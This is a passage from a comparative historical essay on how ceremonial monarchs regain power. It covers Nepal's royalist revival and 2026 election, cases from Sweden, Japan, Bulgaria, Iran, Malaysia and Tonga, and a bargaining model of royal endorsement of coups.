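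Himal Southasian and the International Crisis Group both made such changes central to their explanations well before the king fell. They were right that the country had become harder to rule by decree. But social change does not explain everything. Nepalis had already brought down the Panchayat system in 1990, before there was any private radio or television news, and Birendra kept his throne after that uprising.

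The massacre of 2001 is a weaker explanation. It replaced a well-liked king with his brother Gyanendra, who had little popular support and whose son, Crown Prince Paras, was notorious for his driving accidents. Rumours also blamed Gyanendra for the killings, without evidence. Yet there was no mass protest when he dismissed Deuba in 2002 or took full power in 2005, and polls still showed a preference for a constitutional monarchy when he surrendered. If the massacre had destroyed the throne's standing, the damage should have shown sooner. The massacre probably mattered more because it made king a man who wanted to govern but had no public goodwill to help him when he failed.

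The remaining factor is the king's own choices. He could have worked with the parties against the rebels, as foreign governments kept urging him to, or offered the rebels a settlement, as some Nepalis hoped he had secretly arranged. Instead he fought both at once, with an army that could not defeat even one of them. The parties alone could not fill the streets of Kathmandu, and the Maoists had spent more than a year failing to mobilise the towns. The failures of January 2006 and the success of April show that the king was in serious danger only when the parties and the Maoists acted together, which his takeover had given them the reason to do.

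Gyanendra's last mistake may have been the most damaging. Party leaders had privately agreed to accept a restored parliament, but he did not clearly offer one on 21 April. Three days later, after several hundred thousand people had demonstrated, he had to concede that and much more. Even an offer on the 21st might have come too late to satisfy the crowds, and a restored parliament could still have turned against him. But Birendra had given way to protesters in 1990 and reigned for another eleven years.

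Changes in Nepali society and the war best explain why Gyanendra could not rule as his father, Mahendra, had. Gyanendra's strategy better explains why he also lost the throne. Mahendra's successful takeover counted against him too. In 1990 the parties had trusted a king to live under a constitution, and Acharya, looking back in Nepal News, says they believed the palace had learned its lesson. After a second takeover, it was much harder to argue that a third would not follow.

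The royalist editorial *Call for a Hindu Kingdom* (Peoples' Review, 2026), written for the former king's birthday, claims that India and the West designed the 2006 movement and imposed a republic on an unwilling people. India did help the movement by letting the Maoists and the parties hold talks in Delhi. But in the decisive days of April, India and the main Western powers pressed the parties to settle with the king, and the crowds rejected that advice.

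### The royalist revival of 2025 and the election of 2026

Many Nepalis were disappointed with their republican politicians, and by 2025 some wanted the king back. In February Gyanendra, who had mostly kept quiet about politics since 2008, called on Nepalis to support him for the sake of national unity. Thousands welcomed him at Kathmandu airport in March. Later that month a royalist rally turned violent, two people died and the police arrested more than a hundred, according to International Business Times' *Nepal Royalists Seek Return Of King*. The protesters complained about prices, unemployment and bad schools at least as much as about the constitution.

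Most of them were not asking for a return to the direct royal rule of 2005. Rajendra Lingden, who leads the royalist Rastriya Prajatantra Party (RPP), said he wanted a monarch to guard the national interest, not to rule. That role is close to the one Gyanendra held in 2001, which did not satisfy him.

In September 2025 a movement larger than the royalists' brought down the government. Its young protesters were angry about corruption and a short-lived ban on social media. Sushila Karki, a retired judge, formed an interim government and called an election for 5 March 2026. Royalists argued that the upheaval proved the republic had failed, and they rallied again in January, peacefully this time. The Independent's *Nepalese royalists demand monarchy restoration ahead of March elections* describes the rally as their first since the September protests.

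Days before the 2026 election, Gyanendra released a video message asking for it to be postponed and questioning whether the interim government was legitimate. The Hans India's *Days before Nepal election, former King’s message sparks political controversy* reports that a minister called the statement objectionable and said the election would go ahead. Gyanendra had used the delay of an election to dismiss a prime minister in 2002, but he could not get the 2026 election postponed, and it was held on schedule.

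The royalists did badly in the election. The table shows how many seats the RPP has won since the monarchy ended. Most of the figures come from Asianet Newsable's *Kathmandu*, and the latest is from China Daily's *RSP wins 182 seats in Nepal's parliamentary election* (2026).

| Election | Seats won by the RPP |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 8 |
| 2013 | 13 |
| 2017 | 1 |
| 2022 | 14 |
| 2026 | 5 |

A partial count in The Himalayan Times gave the party 128,344 of about 3.54 million proportional votes, or 3.6 percent. Its only constituency winner, in the mountain district of Jumla, received about a third fewer votes than he had in 2022, according to figures in Himal Press' *RPP opens account as Gyan Bahadur Shahi is elected from Jumla* (2026). Lingden lost his seat, and B360's *Several top leaders of established parties fail to win seats* reports that Kamal Thapa, the home minister who had gone into hiding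 in 2006, also failed to win one.

The Rastriya Swatantra Party, a four-year-old reformist party, won 182 of the 275 seats. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers this the most decisive result since 1959, when the Nepali Congress won control of the parliament that Mahendra later dissolved.

The RPP's share of the vote probably understates sympathy for the monarchy. Peoples' Review claims that many people voted for the new party in the hope of a Hindu kingdom. It offers no evidence, but some voters who liked the king may well have cared more about removing the old parties. The result is therefore better evidence of royalists' political prospects than of public feeling about the monarchy. A lawful restoration would need two-thirds of parliament. Royalists had counted on anger at the old parties, but almost all the angry voters chose someone else.

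The defeat split the movement. On 4 June 2026 the RPP's general secretary, Dhawal Shumsher Rana, left with his supporters to found another party. It was the seventh split in 35 years, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal’s royalist party splits. Monarchy’s place in politics at heart of dispute* (2026). Later that month he began preparing a campaign to restore the monarchy with Durga Prasai, an activist whom the authorities had detained before the election on a charge of trying to disrupt it. In August, Rana visited the former king and they talked at length about current affairs, according to Peoples' Review's *Dhawal Shumsher meets former King Gyanendra* (2026).

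## Other recoveries: Sweden, Japan, Bulgaria, Iran and Malaysia

Gyanendra had an army behind him when he took over Nepal's government, but the monarchs who gained power in Sweden, Bulgaria, Iran and Malaysia started from much weaker positions. In eighteenth-century Sweden the council could sign the king's name without him, and in Bulgaria in 1934 the king approved decrees for officers who had seized power. The main cause of the monarch's gain differed in each country. Japan differs from these four cases because the emperor's office rose in standing while ministers kept making the decisions.

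### Sweden: a king replaced by a stamp

Charles XII, an absolute king, died without children in 1718, near the end of a ruinous war. The Riksdag, a parliament of four estates (nobles, clergy, burghers and peasants), made his sister accept a constitution in return for the crown. From then until 1772, a period Swedes call the Age of Liberty, the king governed with a council that answered to the Riksdag. He had two votes in the council and a casting vote in a tie, so the councillors could outvote him on almost anything.

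Adolf Frederick, who became king in 1751, owed his throne to Russia, which had asked for him as heir after its war with Sweden in the early 1740s. *King Adolf Fredrik*, a page from the Swedish royal palaces (Kungliga slotten), calls him "almost powerless". He tried to block the council by refusing to sign its decisions. The Riksdag that met in 1755 authorised the council to use a stamp of his signature whenever he refused, and the stamp came into use in May 1756.

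Queen Luise Ulrike, a Prussian princess more politically ambitious than her husband, planned a coup that summer. The government discovered the plot and executed eight of those involved. According to the palaces' account, the attempt only reduced the monarch's powers further. The stamp still exists, and the University of Oxford's *Adolf Fredrik's Parliamentary Stamp* uses it to recount her defeat.

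The stamp meant that Adolf Frederick could no longer obstruct the council by refusing to sign. But Nordin (2026), in *How a Swedish king went on strike in 1768*, takes it as a sign that Swedes still thought the king's signature indispensable. The council would not have needed a stamp if its orders had been valid without his name. Sweden also kept crowning its kings and hearing them address the Riksdag from the throne, ceremonies that Nordin discusses at length in *Monarchy in the Age of Liberty*.

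The events of December 1768 support Nordin's reading. The king demanded an extraordinary session of the Riksdag. The immediate issue was a new financial plan, but he also hoped the session would enlarge his powers. When the council would not agree, he announced that he was giving up the government and forbade the council to use his name. The council could stamp his name on a particular paper he refused to sign, but it was much harder to use the stamp once he said he had stopped reigning. Senior officials, including those in charge of the treasury, would not take orders from the council alone. For about a week Sweden had no regular government. Then the council gave in and called the Riksdag, and the king resumed his duties.

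The king had almost no power, but he changed an outcome that his council wanted to keep. He could do this only because the officials stopped working. He gained little from it, because the party that won the election with the court's help did not deliver the constitutional reform he wanted.

After Adolf Frederick died in February 1771, the estates sought to prevent another strike by drafting a new oath for his son, Gustav III. It bound him to reign without interruption, which ruled out threatening to abdicate. Gustav, who was 25 and had been in Paris arranging French money when his father died, chose a different way to recover royal power.

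By 1772 the Riksdag was poorly placed to resist Gustav III. Its two parties, the Hats and the Caps, had depended on foreign subsidies for decades, the Hats mainly on French money and the Caps on Russian and British. After the election of 1771 the commoners' estates attacked the privileges of the nobility, including its hold on high office, so many nobles came to see a stronger king as protection. The harvests had also failed. Russia, Prussia and Austria were dividing up Poland, another kingdom with a weak crown and a parliament open to foreign bribes, and it was easy to imagine that Sweden would be next.

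Gustav planned to start in the provinces. Johan Christopher Toll, an official in the south, would incite a garrison there to rebel, which would give one of the king's brothers an excuse to gather troops. Jacob Magnus Sprengtporten, an officer in Finland, then part of Sweden, would seize the fortress of Sveaborg and sail for Stockholm. Toll's garrison rebelled on 12 August 1772, and Sprengtporten took Sveaborg four days later in a revolt of fewer than 800 men. But the wind kept his ships from crossing, and news of the southern rebellion reached the council first.

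The king had to act with the soldiers he could find in the capital. On 19 August he appealed to the officers of the guard, and nearly all of them followed him. Soldiers locked the councillors in their chamber while Gustav rode through Stockholm to cheering crowds. Nobody died, and two days later, with troops and cannon around the building, the estates accepted a constitution that he had read out to them.

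Under the 1772 Instrument of Government, the king chose the councillors, who mostly advised him and could no longer outvote him on ordinary business. He also decided when the Riksdag met, but he needed the estates' consent to make laws or start an offensive war, and they kept their say over new taxes. He had gained control of the executive in three days, sixteen years after the council began stamping his father's name on documents.

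This is the clearest recovery of all, because Gustav's office had been as weak as any monarch's in Europe, its power rose sharply, and he had used force against the people who held the government. The cause is still debatable. French money helped, but France had paid Swedish politicians for decades without producing a royal revolution. Military planning explains less than it might seem to, since the main force was still in Finland when the coup succeeded. The best comparison is the failed coup of 1756, which the court tried in the same city against the same constitution, though the government uncovered that plot before it began. By 1772 the Riksdag had lost much of its standing, and its nobles and commoners feared each other more than they feared the king.

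Historians also disagree about whether Gustav became an absolute monarch in 1772. Formally, he shared power with the estates, but in 1788 he went to war with Russia without asking them, on the pretext that Russia had attacked first. A group of officers in Finland mutinied. Gustav used public anger at them to turn on the nobility, and in February 1789 three of the four estates passed the Union and Security Act against the nobles' will. The act gave him the right to make war and almost complete control of the administration. In exchange, commoners gained access to most public offices and peasants gained firmer rights to land.

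Many nobles had welcomed Gustav III's takeover in 1772 because they expected him to protect them from the commoners, but in 1789 he used the commoners' support against the nobles. In March 1792 Jacob Johan Anckarström, a former officer who was part of a conspiracy of noblemen, shot him at a masked ball in the Stockholm opera house. Gustav died two weeks later, and his son, Gustav IV Adolf, inherited the same system of government.

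Absolute rule in Sweden ended only with a lost war, in which Russia conquered Finland in 1808 and 1809. On 13 March 1809 a group of officers and officials arrested Gustav IV Adolf. The Riksdag deposed him, chose his uncle as king and adopted a new constitution in June. The constitution left executive power with the king instead of restoring the rules of the Age of Liberty, so the monarchy kept part of what Gustav III had won.

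### Japan: a restored office that ministers used

Unlike Gustav III, who chose his own conspirators and led the coup himself, the Japanese emperor Mutsuhito, known since his death as Meiji, was fifteen when other people restored his power. The shogun, Tokugawa Yoshinobu, had formally handed his authority back to the throne in November 1867, expecting to remain the most important man in any new government. On 3 January 1868 troops from Satsuma and other domains took control of the palace gates in Kyoto, and the court proclaimed the restoration of imperial rule. The victors then fought under the emperor's banner, which made the shogun's supporters rebels against the throne.

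Japan's 1889 constitution gave the emperor more formal power than Gustav had in 1772. Article 4 made him head of the empire and combined the rights of sovereignty in him, and Article 11 gave him supreme command of the army and navy. But Article 55 required a minister to countersign every law, ordinance and rescript concerning affairs of state. Ministers answered to the emperor, not the elected house, but in practice a small group of men who had risen through the restoration chose the prime ministers and submitted their names to him.

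A budget dispute in 1893 shows how Japan's ministers used the throne. The lower house wanted to cut government spending and refused to pay for warships. Prime Minister Itō Hirobumi turned to the emperor, who announced that he would give 300,000 yen a year from court funds for six years and that officials would give up a tenth of their salaries. The emperor's intervention led the elected politicians to reach an agreement, but it served the policy his ministers wanted.

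The emperor's office had been ceremonial for centuries and its authority plainly grew, but the Meiji restoration does not pass the test for a recovery because there is no pattern of the emperor prevailing over ministers who agreed among themselves. He had more influence when they were divided. In 1880, for example, the cabinet split over a proposal to borrow heavily abroad, and he decided against the loan. Historians can dispute how far he usually agreed with his ministers from conviction and how far from habit, and, as in Monaco, there were too few open conflicts to settle the question.

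The men who carried out the restoration already had armies, offices and a programme of their own. They needed an emperor who could authorise their decisions, and had no reason to let him overrule them. This explains the emperor's limited power better than his youth does, since he reigned until 1912.

### Bulgaria: officers who quarrelled over their prisoner

Bulgaria's officers also wanted a monarch to approve their decisions, but they lost control of him within eight months. On 19 May 1934 the Military League, an organisation of army officers, and Zveno, a small political circle that wanted rule by experts, overthrew the elected coalition government. Kimon Georgiev became prime minister, while Damyan Velchev, the colonel who had organised the coup, stayed in the background. The new government closed parliament, banned political parties and ruled by decree.

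King Boris III, on the throne since 1918, signed the decrees. The constitution of 1879 had given the monarch real powers over ministers and the army, but he could hardly use those powers against the people who now commanded the troops. Some of these commanders were republicans, and refusing to sign might have given them a reason to remove him.

Other officers in the league were loyal to the throne. General Pencho Zlatev, the minister of defence, was a firm monarchist who had grown uneasy about his colleagues' republican talk. With their support, Boris brought down Georgiev on 22 January 1935 and made Zlatev prime minister. Boris needed Zlatev only while the army might resist, and three months later replaced him with a civilian, Andrey Toshev. Georgi Kyoseivanov took over in November, stayed for more than four years and largely did what the king wanted.

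Velchev, who had gone abroad, secretly returned that autumn to attempt another coup. The authorities caught him and a court sentenced him to death, but Boris commuted the sentence to imprisonment. In 1936 the government dissolved the league.

The officers unintentionally strengthened Boris by removing the parties and the parliament that had limited him. He did not bring the parties back, and when a parliament met again in 1938, its members had stood as individuals. Boris inherited a state that ran on decrees, whereas simply reversing the coup would have returned him to bargaining with party leaders.

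Boris III's starting position is the weak point in his case under the test for recovery. He was a figurehead only from May 1934 to January 1935, and before that he had been a constitutional king with influence over governments. Bulgaria is therefore better evidence of how a monarch can escape the control of others than of how a long-ceremonial office regains power. How much of the counter-coup he directed is also unclear. The league was already splitting, so the record might look much the same whether he was clever or lucky.

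It is harder to judge how much power Boris had during the Second World War, when Bulgaria was Germany's ally. In 1943 the Bulgarian authorities handed over more than 11,000 Jews from occupied Thrace and Macedonia to the Germans, but after protests at home they did not deport the nearly 50,000 Jews of Bulgaria proper. Historians disagree about how much credit Boris deserves for the decision not to deport them. Anyone who argues that he was powerful enough to prevent those deportations has to explain why he allowed the others.

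The power Boris had regained depended on him personally. He died in August 1943, and a regency took over for his six-year-old son. In September 1944, as the Soviet army entered the country, a coalition that included the communists seized power, with Georgiev as prime minister and Velchev as minister of war. Two years later a referendum under communist control abolished the monarchy.

### Iran: recovery with foreign help

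Boris found allies in the army that had confined him, but Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, also needed help from abroad. He had come to the throne at 21, after Britain and the Soviet Union invaded Iran in 1941 and forced out his father, a dictator. Control of politics passed to the parliament, the Majlis, and to a rapid succession of prime ministers.

The constitution made the Shah's position ambiguous. Under the supplementary laws of 1907, Article 44 freed the monarch from responsibility and made ministers answer to parliament, and Article 45 required a minister's countersignature on royal decrees. But Article 46 let him appoint and dismiss ministers by decree, and Article 50 gave him supreme command of the armed forces. He took Article 50 literally and kept close ties with the officers. He was therefore a ceremonial monarch in civil matters but had more than a ceremonial role in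 the army, much as Birendra did in Nepal after 1990.

He made his first gain without foreign backing. In 1948 British and American diplomats advised him not to upset the balance of the constitution. Then, on 4 February 1949, a gunman wounded him, and the government declared martial law and moved against his political enemies. That spring he convened an assembly, which voted unanimously to let him dissolve parliament, provided that new elections followed.

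This formal power helped the Shah little once he faced a popular opponent. Mohammad Mosaddegh became prime minister in April 1951, promising to nationalise the British-owned oil industry. In July 1952 he demanded control of the war ministry, the Shah refused, and Mosaddegh resigned. Huge demonstrations followed, soldiers killed protesters, and within days the Shah had to reappoint him and give him the ministry. Mosaddegh then cut the palace's budget and limited the Shah's dealings with foreign diplomats, and in the following year the Shah came closest to being a figurehead.

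Mosaddegh then weakened his position by holding a referendum in August 1953 on dissolving parliament, which was turning against him, although the constitution left dissolution to the Shah. Voters had to cast yes and no ballots in separate places, and the official count was 2,043,389 to 1,207, or 99.94 percent in favour. The result convinced few people who did not already support him, and the dissolution left no sitting parliament that could insist on keeping him in office.

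The American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and British intelligence had been planning Mosaddegh's removal with General Fazlollah Zahedi. They paid for hostile newspaper articles and for crowds, and they pressed a hesitant Shah to sign decrees dismissing Mosaddegh and appointing Zahedi. On the night of 15 August, Mosaddegh's guards arrested the colonel who delivered the dismissal. The Shah fled to Baghdad and then to Rome. Four days later, crowds and army units attacked the prime minister's house and the radio station in Tehran. Mosaddegh's government fell after fighting that killed 200 to 300 people.

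The Shah's power grew quickly after that. He removed Zahedi in 1955, and for most of the next two decades he chose prime ministers who carried out his wishes. His case meets the test from mid-1952 onward, but less clearly before then because he had never given up control of the army.

The CIA acknowledged its part in the coup in documents released in 2013, but historians disagree about how much that part mattered. Some argue that Mosaddegh would have stayed in power without foreign money and planning against him. Others point out that the foreigners' plan had failed by 16 August, and that officers, clergy and former allies of Mosaddegh had their own reasons to act three days later. The timing supports the second view, but without foreign pressure on the Shah there might have been no decree dismissing Mosaddegh, and without the decree officers would have found it harder to say that they were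 obeying the lawful ruler.

A similar dispute concerns the decree itself. The text of Article 46 seems to allow the dismissal, but Mosaddegh's defenders reply that by custom a shah acted only on parliament's vote. That would make the shah's power under Article 46 a formal one, like some of the powers the British monarch holds on paper.

The foreign help also allowed the Shah's opponents to describe him as a ruler whom Washington and London had installed, and the description was still effective 25 years later. When students seized the American embassy in November 1979, many of them said they feared a repeat of the 1953 coup. But the coup only partly explains his fall in January 1979. By then he also had a feared secret police and a single legal party, and he faced high inflation and a hostile clergy. The most damaging effect of the coup may have been on his own habits, because with an army,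 American aid and later a great deal of oil money behind him, he had little need to win over people who could have supported him in 1978.

### Malaysia: what a hung parliament gave the king

Malaysia's king gained influence without soldiers, a coup or a new law. Every five years, the rulers of nine Malay states choose one of themselves as head of state, the Yang di-Pertuan Agong. Under Article 40 of the Federal Constitution, he must act on the cabinet's advice but may use his own discretion in appointing a prime minister and in refusing a request to dissolve parliament. Article 43 requires him to appoint a member of the lower house who "in his judgment" is likely to command its confidence. One coalition won every general election from independence in 1957 until 2018, so the king seldom had to decide who had majority support.

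In February 2020 Malaysia's governing coalition broke up when some of its members tried to form a new majority, and Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad resigned. The king, Abdullah of Pahang, interviewed the members of the lower house over two days to find out whom they supported, and on 29 February he named Muhyiddin Yassin prime minister. Mahathir claimed the support of 114 of the 222 members, a majority, but the king did not reopen the question, and parliament did not vote on it when it next met.

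That appointment remains the most contested act of the period. Members of parliament had changed sides from day to day, so the king's count may have been correct when he made his choice but out of date by the ceremony. Parliament did not vote promptly, so nobody could check his count.

He also disagreed openly with Muhyiddin, whom he had appointed. In October 2020 Muhyiddin asked for a state of emergency, which would have spared him a vote on his budget. His official reason was the coronavirus pandemic. The king consulted the other rulers and refused, but he agreed to a second request in January 2021. That July a minister told parliament that the government had revoked the emergency ordinances, and the palace publicly replied that the king had not consented. Muhyiddin resigned in August.

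Lawyers disagree about whether the king may refuse an emergency that the cabinet requests. Article 150 refers to his being satisfied that a grave emergency exists, but under the general rule in Article 40 he would have to accept the cabinet's view. The legal question mattered less because Muhyiddin had a majority of two or three seats at best and risked losing his own supporters if he attacked a popular king. The August resignation is weaker evidence of royal power than the October refusal, because some of Muhyiddin's parliamentary allies had already withdrawn their support by then.

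The general election of November 2022 gave the king an even more open choice. Anwar Ibrahim's alliance, Pakatan Harapan, won 82 seats and Muhyiddin's Perikatan Nasional won 74, both short of the 112 needed for a majority. Barisan Nasional, the coalition that had once governed without interruption, won 30 and at first would not back either man. The king proposed that the two largest alliances govern together, which would have given them 156 seats, but Muhyiddin refused. The king then spoke to Barisan Nasional's members, and the coalition agreed to join a unity government as long as Muhyiddin did not lead it. Together, Anwar's alliance and Barisan Nasional had 112 seats, and parties from Borneo added a comfortable margin. The king appointed Anwar prime minister on 24 November.

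The king's choice was real but limited. He could break a deadlock by telling politicians what he expected and giving them an honourable reason to change their minds. He could not have installed a prime minister whom most members opposed, and he did not get the government he first suggested. This counts as a mild recovery under the test. The office had been mostly ceremonial, and the king prevailed over a prime minister who wanted an emergency, but his influence shrinks whenever a party wins a clear majority. Parliament also made such deadlocks less likely in 2022, when it amended the constitution to restrict party switching.

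### Whether Tonga belongs beside Malaysia

King Tupou VI of Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, has made a more lasting gain than Malaysia's king. His brother had given up most of an absolute monarch's powers before the 2010 election. The cabinet became answerable to a mostly elected parliament, but the king kept the right to veto laws and dissolve parliament. In August 2017 Tupou VI dissolved parliament in a move against Prime Minister 'Akilisi Pohiva, whose party then won the election.

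The next clash was over two ministries. In February 2024 the secretary of the Privy Council, a body of advisers appointed by the king, wrote that the king had withdrawn his "confidence and consent" from Prime Minister Siaosi Sovaleni as minister for the armed forces and from Fekita 'Utoikamanu as foreign minister. The cabinet replied that under clause 51(3)(a) of the constitution the king could dismiss a minister only on the prime minister's recommendation. In *Uncharted waters*, Senituli (2024), a lawyer who had advised Pohiva, agreed that the letter did not legally revoke either appointment. Senituli also noted that the government defended 'Utoikamanu but did not mention Sovaleni's own post, perhaps because the king could dissolve parliament if Sovaleni fought back.

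Sovaleni and other ministers attended a traditional apology ceremony with the king in March, and in April the two ministers holding the disputed posts gave them up. By then Crown Prince Tupouto'a 'Ulukalala had already led a defence delegation to Tokyo, Wright reports in *Tonga’s prime minister resigns as defense minister following pressure from king*. The king had changed who ran two ministries, though he had no legal power to dismiss either minister. In December 2024 Sovaleni resigned as prime minister before a vote of no confidence. National Indigenous Times' *Tongan King's move to appoint Crown Prince son to handle foreign affairs* quotes Senituli calling Sovaleni's successor, 'Aisake Eke, a "yes man".

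A statute then made part of the change permanent. The Crown Prince, who had become foreign minister in early 2025, introduced a bill to replace his ministry with His Majesty's Diplomatic Services, and parliament passed it on 5 August. Opponents petitioned against it, but Tonga's Attorney General's Office now lists it as law in *Recent Acts*. According to the Parliament of Tonga's *Parliament passes His Majesty's Diplomatic Service Bill 2025*, the new body takes over the ministry's staff and assets and also manages immigration in the national interest as "His Majesty and Cabinet" determine it.

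That last phrase leaves the cabinet some control, but Tongans disagree about how much. Kaniva Tonga's *Govt misleads on King's new board* (2025) points out that clause 5 authorises the king to establish and maintain the service but makes the government pay for it, with no guarantee that he or his board will answer for the money. Kefu, a former government legal adviser, told New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2025), that the service would still be subject to the law and that its link with the cabinet would keep its finances and staffing in order. He also thought that neither the palace nor the politicians had properly understood how the 2010 reforms divided foreign affairs between them. There was certainly confusion in 2024, when the ministry had two rival chief administrators, one appointed by the king and the other by the government.

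Tonga is closer to Liechtenstein than to Malaysia, because its king started with large formal powers, as Liechtenstein's prince did, and did not need a divided parliament to give him a choice. The Tongan office as a whole was never ceremonial after 2010, so it fails that part of the test, but the king did regain some power over defence and foreign affairs despite open resistance from the cabinet.

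The arrangement has survived a change of government. Lord Fakafānua, a noble and former speaker, became prime minister after the November 2025 election, according to the Australian government's *Tonga country brief* (DFAT). The CIA's *Leaders and Cabinet Members* (2026) lists the Crown Prince as minister for the diplomatic services and the armed forces in August 2026. Because he sits in the cabinet, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the two ministries answer to the prime minister or to the palace. The ministries will probably not have to choose until the prime minister and the palace disagree.

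## The conditions under which a ceremonial office recovers power

Ceremonial monarchs differ in how much the people who govern need them. Huntington (1968), in *Political Order in Changing Societies*, distinguished two kinds of monarchy in which the king does not rule. In an oligarchical monarchy, soldiers and officials govern in the king's name, and their right to do so still comes mainly from the throne. Thailand in the mid-twentieth century was one of his examples. In a parliamentary monarchy, such as those of Scandinavia, that right comes from the voters. Losing the king's approval therefore deprived a Thai general of his best claim to office, but would do little harm to a Norwegian prime minister with a majority.

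The recoveries from Sweden to Tonga suggest seven conditions that might help a monarch regain power.

- Unrepealed formal powers: legal rights that the monarch has stopped using but that nobody has taken away.
- A dependent ally: a person or group with troops or votes who needs the monarch's endorsement.
- Independent money: income or property that parliament cannot cut.
- Weak rivals: opponents who are divided or have lost public respect.
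- A credible threat to leave: the ability to withdraw at less cost to the monarch than to everyone else.
- An able holder with time: a monarch who wants power, can use it and will be there for years.
- Foreign backing or tolerance: help from other states, or at least no punishment.

### Formal powers

Iran in 1953 is the best example of a monarch regaining control through powers that were never repealed. The Shah's old right to dismiss ministers let officers claim that they were obeying the law. Malaysia's king also needed no new law to choose a prime minister in 2020.

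Formal powers seem neither necessary nor sufficient for a monarch to regain power. Gustav III of Sweden had almost none before his coup of 1772, and King Bhumibol gained a great deal of power while Thailand had no constitution. Earlier, a favourable constitution had not protected Bhumibol from the officers who staged the 1951 coup. Formal powers mostly give people who already want to obey the monarch a respectable reason to do so.

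### An ally who needs the throne

Field Marshal Sarit, who had troops but little other claim to rule, fits this condition best. An ally need not have an army. In Malaysia the king dealt with politicians who were short of a majority, and in Liechtenstein a governing party, and then most voters, supported the Prince. Tonga fits least well, because the king forced out two ministers without any obvious ally, though parliament included nobles and he could threaten to dissolve it.

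A king's alliance with army officers can fail, as it did in Greece. When a group of colonels seized power in April 1967, King Constantine accepted their government, which Stepan and colleagues describe as siding with the coup. That December he tried to overthrow it with the help of loyal generals. Junior officers arrested the generals, the king fled to Rome, and the colonels appointed a regent. The king's attempt failed because the generals could not deliver their troops, and the colonels, who controlled those troops, no longer needed him.

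### Independent money

Kuwait is the best evidence that money helps a monarch regain power from a parliament. In the nineteenth century its ruling family, the Sabahs, could not collect taxes and lived on donations from merchants, who expected services in return. In 1938 the merchants set up a parliament and used customs duties to pay for a police force and public works. The Sabahs later recovered many of their powers. Stepan and colleagues report that oil provided 88 percent of government revenue between 1972 and 1999, a larger share than natural resources provided in any other country. In May 2024 the emir suspended parliament for up to four years. But the Sabahs were never figureheads, so Kuwait is only indirect evidence about ceremonial monarchs.

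In Thailand, political alliances mostly came before secure wealth. The palace gained secure control of its property through its alliances with generals, under Sarit and again in 2017 and 2018. In Liechtenstein, private wealth helped the Prince from the start because he could afford to leave.

### Weak rivals

The best evidence for this condition comes from Sweden, where a coup failed in 1756 but another succeeded in 1772, when nobles and commoners had turned against each other.

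Division among political parties is not enough to restore a monarch's power. After the Belgian election of June 2010, the parties took 541 days to form a government. King Albert II appointed one mediator after another, while a caretaker cabinet kept the country running. Once the parties agreed, he had no more power than before, because none of them had needed his help to defeat the others.

Hindsight can also mislead, because a side that has lost usually looks divided afterwards. Evidence from before the outcome, such as the seat counts in Malaysia's hung parliament of 2022, is more reliable. Liechtenstein is a doubtful case by that standard, because the Prince would have beaten a united opposition too.

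### A credible threat to leave

The Swedish king's strike of 1768 and the Prince of Liechtenstein's letter to voters both worked because other people feared being left without a monarch. The same thing happened in Nepal in 1950. When King Tribhuvan fled to the Indian embassy, the Rana government crowned his three-year-old grandson Gyanendra, who would later take power in 2005. India went on treating Tribhuvan as king, so the Ranas did not get the recognition that a king was supposed to bring them.

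King Prajadhipok of Siam had less success with a threat to leave, because the government was content with his replacement in 1935, a schoolboy living abroad. In Belgium in 1990, King Baudouin refused to sign a law legalising abortion. His ministers used a legal procedure to declare him unable to reign and signed the law themselves, and parliament restored him within two days. A threat to leave is therefore weaker when the monarch is easier to replace.

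### The person on the throne

Huntington observed that countries moved more easily to ceremonial monarchy when the king was mad, a child or a playboy, because people saw that they could manage without an active ruler. A capable king seems to make this transition harder, as Bhumibol's authority late in his reign suggests. The king's willingness matters as much as his ability. When someone asked the Shah why he did not become a constitutional monarch, he reportedly replied that he would behave like the king of Sweden once Iranians behaved like Swedes.

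A long reign helps a monarch who can gather allies and trade favours, but it does little for one who faces a series of governments with secure majorities. Elizabeth II reigned in Britain for seventy years without any lasting gain in power. Malaysia's king serves for only five years, yet Abdullah chose a prime minister in 2020, about a year into his reign.

### Foreign backing or tolerance

Foreign help probably mattered most in Iran. Such help can also keep a ruling monarch in power. In 2011, when about a fifth of Bahrain's citizens joined protests, Saudi Arabia sent a thousand troops to support the royal family.

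Foreign disapproval, however, does not always weaken a monarch. Corbett, Veenendaal and Ugyel argue in *Why Monarchy Persists in Small States* that people in a small, vulnerable country may see the monarch as its protector. The Prince of Liechtenstein used the Council of Europe's criticism to present himself in that role. Gyanendra suffered more from disapproval because his army relied on foreign suppliers, and foreign support for his offer of April 2006 did not save him. How much a monarch depends on other states matters more than how warmly they regard him.

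### What an endorsement is worth

A simple bargaining model explains why the ally matters so much. A coup leader wants a prize worth *R*. He wins with probability *p* on his own and *q* with royal endorsement, and he promises the monarch a concession *C* if he wins. Alone, he can expect *pR*. With the monarch he can expect *q*(*R* − *C*), so he accepts the deal as long as

*q*(*R* − *C*) ≥ *pR*, which means *C* ≤ *R*(1 − *p*/*q*).

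As an illustration, if *R* is 100, *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.75, the coup leader will concede up to about 33. He then has a 0.75 chance of keeping 67, which is worth about 50, the same as he could expect without the endorsement. If the endorsement makes no difference, *q* equals *p* and he concedes nothing. The officers who restored the old Thai constitution in 1951 acted as if the endorsement made no difference.

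A monarch may get less than this maximum. If he demands concessions in advance, the coup leader risks granting them and then losing, so the most the leader will offer falls to *R*(*q* − *p*), or 25. If the monarch accepts a promise instead, the leader may break it after winning, as Thai officers did with the royalists who had helped them in 1947. A monarch does better with concessions that an ally cannot easily take back, such as a public following.

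The monarch also has a minimum he will accept, because he could lose the throne if he endorses a coup that fails. Suppose he would lose *L* if it failed and nothing by staying out. With *q* at 0.75, he needs 0.75 × *C* to be at least 0.25 × *L*, so *C* must be at least a third of *L*. If he would lose 60, he asks for at least 20, and a deal is possible between 20 and 33. If he would lose more than 100, no deal is possible. In practice, staying out may also be dangerous, particularly when the soldiers are already in the palace, and a frightened monarch will settle for less.

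When rivals are weak, more than one may seek the monarch's endorsement. Suppose the monarch would otherwise endorse the other side, which would cut the coup leader's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.25. The most the coup leader will concede then rises to 100 × (1 − 0.25/0.75), or about 67. The monarch can demand twice as much as before, although his endorsement still gives the coup leader the same 0.75 chance of winning.

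Repeated deals can also increase the concessions a monarch can demand. In the next table, *p* stays at 0.5, and the monarch uses each concession, perhaps a travel permit or a larger budget, to win followers, which raises *q* by 0.05.

| Deal | Ally's chance with endorsement (*q*) | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 9 |
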